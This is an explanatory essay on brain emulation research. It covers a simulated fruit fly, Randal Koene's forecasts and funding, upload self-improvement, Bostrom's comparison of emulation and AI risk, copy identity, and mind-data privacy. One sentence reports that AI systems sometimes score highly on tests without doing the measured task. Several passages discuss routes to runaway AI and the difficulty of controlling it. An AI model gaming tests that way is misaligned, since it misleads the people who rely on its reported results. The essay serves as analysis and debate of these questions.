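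These neurons send instructions to controllers that move the legs. Eon's team adapted the controllers from an existing virtual fly, where they had learned to walk by imitating real flies. The team chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. It compared this to predicting a car's movements from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. Signals from the visual system reach the brain but have little effect on behaviour, and the team called them somewhat "decorative". Learning is largely missing, as are internal states such as hunger.

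The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explained in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that every neuron in the brain model has the same threshold, delay and other settings. The strength of each connection is its number of synapses multiplied by a constant that Shiu's team found by trial and error and used for the whole brain. Mineault was impressed that such a crude model produces feeding responses at all, but wrote that "we have not uploaded flies". Schons added that in Shiu's feeding test, most of the virtual brain was silenced so that it would not interfere.

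Koene's foundation, Carboncopies, was harsher in an unsigned article, *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded*. It objected that a body with a built-in ability to walk can hide flaws in the simulated brain. If the body turns any signal into a normal step, even a random number generator could look like a fly. Carboncopies wanted evidence that the simulated neurons fire in the same patterns as those of a living fly, including when the fly is doing nothing in particular.

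Whether Eon's fly counts therefore depends on the definition. The website of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* lists five requirements for a "minimal brain emulation". The model must include nearly all the neurons, follow an accurate connectome, represent different cell types, use at least simple spiking neurons and run at the timescale of spikes. Eon's brain arguably meets four of these. It does poorly on cell types, because its neurons all work alike except that some excite their neighbours and others inhibit them. As Zanichelli and colleagues stressed, meeting the minimum would not make it accurate. *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) similarly treats Shiu's model as a genuine whole-brain spiking model, but one with "highly simplified neuronal dynamics".

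Eon's fly falls short of Koene's standards. Its wiring comes from an individual fly, unlike that of the statistical models he called simulations. But the behaviour of its neurons does not, and nobody took the central step of his method, which is to fit the neurons to recordings of that fly. Koene did allow for a "first, draft version" in 2014, and someone generous could call Eon's fly a draft of a brain, though hardly of a whole fly.

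Eon used a map of the brain alone, without the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* described a map of the entire nervous system, from a study published in *Nature* in June 2026. In that map, distributed local circuits coordinate behaviour. Researchers soon began to simulate brain and cord together, as in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026). In one such attempt, according to the subtitle of *The cyborg fly* (2026), "reflexes survive engineered actuators, coordination needs stand-ins".

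Koene's date could still turn out to be about right. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* describes faithful emulation of brains with under a million neurons as increasingly plausible, "potentially within the decade". His reasoning has held up less well. He made the forecast conditional on activity recording, but no one has yet recorded more than 90% of any brain's neurons at once. Brain mapping advanced first, and the cost of reconstructing a neuron fell from about $16,500 for the original worm connectome to roughly $100 in recent zebrafish projects, partly because AI took over much of the tracing.

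### Who pays for it

That report puts the cost of emulating a small brain in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Koene had never had access to funding on that scale. According to *SIM video podcast interview with Dr. Randal A. Koene*, Tecnalia had intended his department in Spain to do long-term work before it lost its funding in the financial crisis.

In 2011 he supported prizes as a way to encourage the research, and his foundation, Carboncopies, now runs some with the Brain Preservation Foundation. Four papers on memory won $25,000 each at the Society for Neuroscience meeting in November 2025, as Carboncopies (2025) reported in its newsletter. A further $100,000 is on offer to the first team to read a non-trivial memory from only a static map of synapses. A win would bear directly on the dispute with Fairhall, because it would show that at least one kind of memory is visible in the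 wiring. But the organizers are still working out what "non-trivial" means, and a prize of this size won't pay for the experiments needed to win it.

In 2014 Koene suggested giving neural prostheses to more groups of patients, including people with paralysis or damage to the hippocampus, to speed up the development of tools that emulation also needs. He didn't spell out the finances, but medicine has more money than emulation research, and health systems will pay for a device that treats paralysis long before anyone pays for an emulation. By 2018 he was also asking what startups such as Kernel and Neuralink could do that universities could not.

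This works only as long as patients and emulation researchers need the same tools. Koene thought most of the specifications were the same for both. But an implant for one damaged region can be very useful with a few thousand electrodes, so a successful prosthesis company might never have a reason to build the whole-brain recorder Koene wanted. Schons noted that electrodes also damage the tissue they pass through and are hard to scale up to large volumes. Koene hoped in 2014 that wireless implants might help, and mentioned Berkeley's "neural dust", whose prototypes were then 126 micrometres in size.

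Koene's current project needs much less money, because it uses artificial brains. In the Brain Emulation Challenge, his team generates a synthetic brain on a computer, so that its wiring and workings are fully known, and produces the data that a laboratory might have collected from it. Other researchers try to reconstruct the brain from those data. The organizers can then compare each attempt with the original and see where it went wrong, which is impossible with real tissue because nobody has the right answer. Koene and six colleagues presented the project at the same 2025 meeting, and Carboncopies likened it to ImageNet, the shared set of labelled pictures that helped researchers compare image-recognition systems.

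The challenge reflects a change of priorities. In 2018 Koene said that the greatest problem was "undoubtedly still" getting enough data from the brain. By the end of 2025 Carboncopies thought the main obstacle was building working models from the data and validating them. It wrote that no brain, even one with a few hundred neurons, had a validated working model. Zanichelli and colleagues agreed that the field lacks common tests, but they still thought that models were severely short of data. The two positions are compatible if Carboncopies meant wiring diagrams by "data" and Zanichelli and colleagues meant recordings of activity. Fly researchers have plenty of wiring data but far too few recordings of activity.

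A synthetic brain can't show which biological details matter, because it contains only what its designers put in. If they leave out the changes in excitability that Fairhall described, a reconstruction method could score perfectly on the synthetic brain and still fail on a real one. At the foundation's workshop in February 2025, Konrad Kording argued that inferring how neurons function from data is fundamentally hard and may require measurements at the level of molecules. In 2014, Koene had hoped to avoid such measurements for most of the brain.

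## Artificial intelligence, personal identity and control of mind data in the later interviews

A working emulation of a human brain would be an intelligent machine as well as a person, so worries about runaway AI also apply to uploads. Koene discussed this in January 2019, when Allen Sulzen asked him about *Transcendence*, a film in which a scientist's uploaded mind quickly surpasses everyone around it. Koene liked the film but thought its connection between uploading and runaway AI was "a bit forced".

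### Would an upload keep improving itself?

An intelligence explosion is a runaway process in which an AI improves itself faster and faster. Koene told the Carboncopies podcast that people could then predict the AI about as well as mice can predict people. He said the AI needs a measurable goal, so that it can measure whether a change has made it better. He also said its changes must have predictable effects, so that it can select what to adjust next.

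Koene thought a simple AI whose parts all work the same way could meet these conditions most easily. A brain combines many different functions. To remember an event, for example, it holds a few patterns in short-term memory, then keeps them for days through chemical changes at the synapses, and later changes the synapses themselves. At night it replays old and new patterns together, which links them. Emotion affects which patterns it keeps. Strengthening one of these steps in an upload could easily disrupt the others. Koene said nobody had "yet pointed out how that should work" when discussing a brain that improves itself exponentially.

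He added that nobody had found the exact mechanism for AI either, because otherwise someone would probably have built it. That doesn't follow, since physicists described the nuclear chain reaction years before anyone built a reactor.

Koene's argument works well against the film. A human brain has no list of settings to adjust, and moving it into a computer wouldn't supply one. But an upload could improve itself without predicting the effect of each change, just as dog breeders who knew nothing about genes got results by breeding from the animals they liked. It could make a hundred copies of itself, change each one slightly, give them all the same engineering problems, and start again from the best performer. The problems provide the measurable goal, so the brain doesn't need to contain one.

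Six months earlier, Koene had described most of what this requires. He told Knowing Neurons that people with artificial brains could duplicate them, experiment with changes and restore a backup if an experiment went wrong. He also pointed out that biological neurons fire at most about 1,000 times a second, while an artificial neuron might fire a million or a billion times.

Speed alone could matter a great deal. In a passage collected in *brain emulation*, the economist James Miller imagined an emulation of the mathematician John von Neumann on computers that double in speed every year. After 20 years it would run a million times faster and could do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. Somebody else is still making the computers faster, so this isn't yet an explosion. It could become one if many such copies designed the next computers, although factories and physical experiments would still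 take time.

Koene was right that uploading need not cause an intelligence explosion. Most random changes to a brain would probably do harm, and the economist Robin Hanson wrote in the same collection that an emulation "can be tweaked in a limited number of ways". But Koene hadn't shown that an explosion was unlikely.

His doubts are also hard to reconcile with one of his main reasons for uploading. In his 2018 talk for Carboncopies, he warned that humans might soon play "an increasingly minor role" among intelligent beings and that adapting might be necessary for survival. In an undated interview with Vice, he described AI as one possible "life form that we compete with". If AI can improve itself explosively and uploads can't, uploading won't let people keep up. Koene's positions are consistent only if AI improves slowly enough for uploads to match it.

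### Deep learning in 2019 and AI in 2026

Koene's doubts about an AI explosion came partly from his view of deep learning, which trains large networks of simple artificial neurons. He told Sulzen that deep learning is "really just the way that patterns are stored in cortex", and that the brain uses many other methods for good reason. The AI of 2019 could label images, translate and transcribe speech, but Koene said that no AI could combine such abilities, grasp context, choose what to remember, develop a personality, set its own goals and solve complex problems.

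Most of that list is now out of date. AI systems built on large neural networks handle text, images and speech together, work for hours as agents, and have solved several famous open problems in mathematics. They sometimes pursue aims that nobody gave them, such as getting a high score on a test without doing the task it was meant to measure.

AI also does a growing share of AI research. It writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and carries out some research tasks without help, though people still direct much of the work. So AI now helps to improve itself, but it is not clear that this has become a runaway process.

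These results are evidence against Koene's suspicion that networks of one basic kind could not achieve general intelligence. They are weaker evidence against his belief that intelligence needs several methods, because developers add search, outside tools and stored notes to the networks.

Koene also expected that AI would help analyse brain data and build replacements for brain functions, and that discoveries in neuroscience would be "absolutely essential" for AI. His prediction about AI's use in neuroscience has held up well, since AI now does much of the tracing in brain maps. His claim that AI would depend on neuroscience looks doubtful, because most of the progress in AI since 2019 has come from more computing power, more data and better training methods, not from discoveries about the brain.

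### Nick Bostrom's workshop and book

Sulzen then brought up *Superintelligence*, in which Nick Bostrom treats uploading as one of several routes to machines far more intelligent than people. Before writing the book, Bostrom had invited Koene and others to Oxford to discuss how runaway AI might happen. Koene asked where uploading fits, since it might protect people against runaway AI or be another way to produce it. He wanted to know first what runaway AI requires and whether an uploaded brain meets those requirements. He thought the book had "glossed over" this subject and that it deserved its own chapter.

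Bostrom did give the question a good deal of attention. Chapter 14 asks whether society should promote emulation, and a reading-group post, *Superintelligence 27*, summarizes the answer. Bostrom considered three possible safety advantages over AI and had doubts about each:

- People know how human brains perform. But they know much less about how a modified brain would behave.
- An emulation would inherit human values. But humans are often not very nice, and a rough copy might do useful work without keeping the original's values.
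- Emulations might take off more slowly, which would give people more time to control them. But Bostrom saw no clear reason to expect this, and a slow take-off makes it more likely that several competing powers emerge.

He also saw a danger that the research itself might produce neuromorphic AI, which borrows features of the brain without reproducing any particular person. Eth (2017), who compared the safety of different routes to human-level AI, noted that Bostrom considered the neuromorphic route less safe than either emulation or AI built from scratch.

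Even if emulation went well, people would later face a second transition, from emulations to more powerful AI. Suppose, with invented numbers, that going straight to AI carries a 20% risk of catastrophe and that emulation carries 5%. Emulation first is then safer overall only if the later move to AI carries a risk below about 16%, because

$$0.95\,(1-r)>0.80 \quad\text{requires}\quad r<0.158.$$

Emulations might lower *r* because they could be faster and more numerous than the humans who would otherwise have to control the AI. Bostrom concluded that emulation would probably reduce the risk from the first transition, but that its effect on the total risk was unclear.

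Koene's narrower complaint is more reasonable. Bostrom suggested that emulations might get ahead of humanity "only in speed and size of population", while an AI could combine all the available computing power into one giant intellect. This comes close to Koene's question, but Bostrom describes a possible result without explaining whether or how a brain could redesign itself.

Koene asked the question again in March 2019, at a Carboncopies workshop on AI safety. Keith Wiley, who was on the foundation's board and took part in the panels, paraphrased the discussion in *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019). In his opening remarks, Koene said that a single malicious person might upload first and become all-powerful, and that emulation research might reveal how to build a dangerous AI.

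His guests were not very hopeful about uploading as protection. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and of several organizations concerned with AI risk, compared it to helping horses keep up with cars. He also worried that emulations could become more capable by giving up part of their humanity, and so start a kind of take-off that ordinary AI would not. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel was closer to Koene's January position and thought emulation was a terrible way to develop self-improving AI.

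Koene and Anders Sandberg of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute concluded that emulation research might not help AI much. Wiley's explanation was that engineers can reproduce what neurons do without understanding the brain's algorithms. This is hard to reconcile with Koene's claim, two months earlier, that neuroscience would be essential to AI. Emulation researchers might not need to understand the data they collect, but AI researchers could study the same data in order to understand it.

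Later events have made the question less urgent. In Bostrom's analysis, the case for promoting emulation is stronger if emulation and advanced AI would arrive at about the same time. AI is already doing research, while human emulation still appears to be decades away, so emulation is unlikely to arrive in time to protect anyone from the first very powerful AIs.

### One person and two copies

An upload that improves itself by testing copies must decide what to do with those that fail. Deleting them could be like closing a program or like killing someone, depending on what a copy is.

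In 2018, Koene compared gradually replacing the parts of a person's brain to the ship of Theseus, whose owners replace every plank over the years. He said the person would "probably" still be the same person. But he said an electronic brain would be almost trivial to copy, and asked, "So at that point, who's you?"

He took his answer from his friend Wiley. On this view, nobody can justify calling one copy the rightful heir to the original. The person branches like a family tree into several people who share "a common ancestor person".

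Suppose Anna has an electronic brain and makes two copies of it at noon on Monday. The original goes home, one copy flies to Paris and the other to Tokyo. All three remember Monday's breakfast, but by evening each has memories the others lack. The copies can't both be strictly identical to Anna, because they would then be identical to each other, and one is in Paris while the other is in Tokyo. The branching view avoids this problem by treating Anna before noon as the ancestor of three people, none of whom has a better claim to be her than the others.

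Someone could object that the Anna who went home is the original because she still has the same hardware. Wiley's view has to treat this as a fact about her history that gives her no special claim to Anna's identity. Koene's approval of this view is also a change from 2011, when he thought the details of the uploading process might matter. If all the branches have equal claims, a sudden copy seems to be as much Anna's successor as the result of a slow replacement.

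All three remember buying Anna's house and promising to repay her loan. The branching view rules out giving everything to one of them simply because she is the "real" Anna, but it doesn't settle whether they should split the house or whether each owes the full debt.

It also changes what a backup can do. Suppose the Anna in Tokyo dies on Friday and a technician starts a new copy from Monday's file. The copy is another descendant of Monday's Anna. It is more like a sister to the woman who died on Friday, and nothing she experienced after Monday survives. Koene's case for backups is therefore strongest for people who care about the survival of their earlier selves, and weaker for the person facing death.

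Koene complicated this by suggesting that the same brain could run on five machines that check one another, as critical aircraft systems do. Correcting a machine whose output differs because of a fault looks like a repair, but overwriting one of five brains that have spent a week in different cities would erase a person. The branching view needs to explain how much copies must differ before they count as different people, and Koene didn't do so in the episode.

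All this assumes that copies have experiences. Koene told Vice that they would, because experience is a kind of processing and a copy would include all of that processing. On Knowing Neurons, Adrienne Fairhall said it was an open question whether a computational brain would ever feel the same, since human emotions draw on bodily sensations, such as those in the gut.

### Who controls the data

In 2011, Koene worried that other people might own or manipulate the information that makes up a mind. In 2018, he told Knowing Neurons that the possibility of others reading or changing someone's thoughts was a "valid concern". He compared brain maps, prostheses and emulations to video, DNA samples and EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity from the scalp. Each raises questions of ownership, privacy and control.

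Comparing mind data to DNA understates the problem, because a DNA sample reveals things about a person but can't be run as a mind. Someone who holds a working emulation file might be able to question the person in it, or make a thousand copies and put them to work. Sandberg had also asked whether lawyers could subpoena memories from a digital mind.

The artificial brains Koene hopes for would also make mind data harder to protect. In his Carboncopies talk he complained that the biological brain "isn't optimized for access or monitoring", and he told Knowing Neurons that people might one day learn from one another's experience by translating patterns between brains. But poor access also keeps thoughts private, so any connection that lets a friend share a memory would need protection against everyone else.

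Rafael Yuste had a more specific proposal in the same episode. He and 24 other experts wanted to add four rights to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, covering mental privacy, free will, personal identity and equal access to neurotechnology. He also wanted laws to treat mental data like donated organs, which nobody may buy or sell.

A ban on sales would remove one motive for collecting brain data, but it fits uploads only partly because a file, unlike a donated kidney, can be copied without its owner losing it or even noticing. Branching creates another problem. If the Anna in Paris publishes her memories, she also exposes every secret that the other two had before Monday noon. Each branch has a reasonable claim to those memories, so one branch's consent can't protect the others' privacy.

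Access depends on cost as well as law. Knowing Neurons gave the example of Japan's K supercomputer, which cost about $10 million a year to operate and took 40 minutes to simulate one second of activity in about 1% of a brain. Computing has become much cheaper since then, but an upload would still have to pay for electricity and hardware to keep thinking, and could be shut down if it fell behind on the bills.

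Koene returned to some of these subjects in the SingularityNET interview, from August 2024 or earlier. According to Lifeboat Foundation's *The Ethics, Challenges, and Future of Whole Brain Emulation & AGI*, he discussed equal access to AI, data ownership, and how existing social and political systems might influence artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The description doesn't give his opinions or specify whether "data ownership" meant brain recordings or the data that companies use to train AI.

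According to the time stamps, the discussion of access and ownership lasts 80 seconds, and the discussion of the effects of AGI lasts a little over two minutes. Brain function and memory, which Koene had studied since McGill, take up more than 12 minutes.
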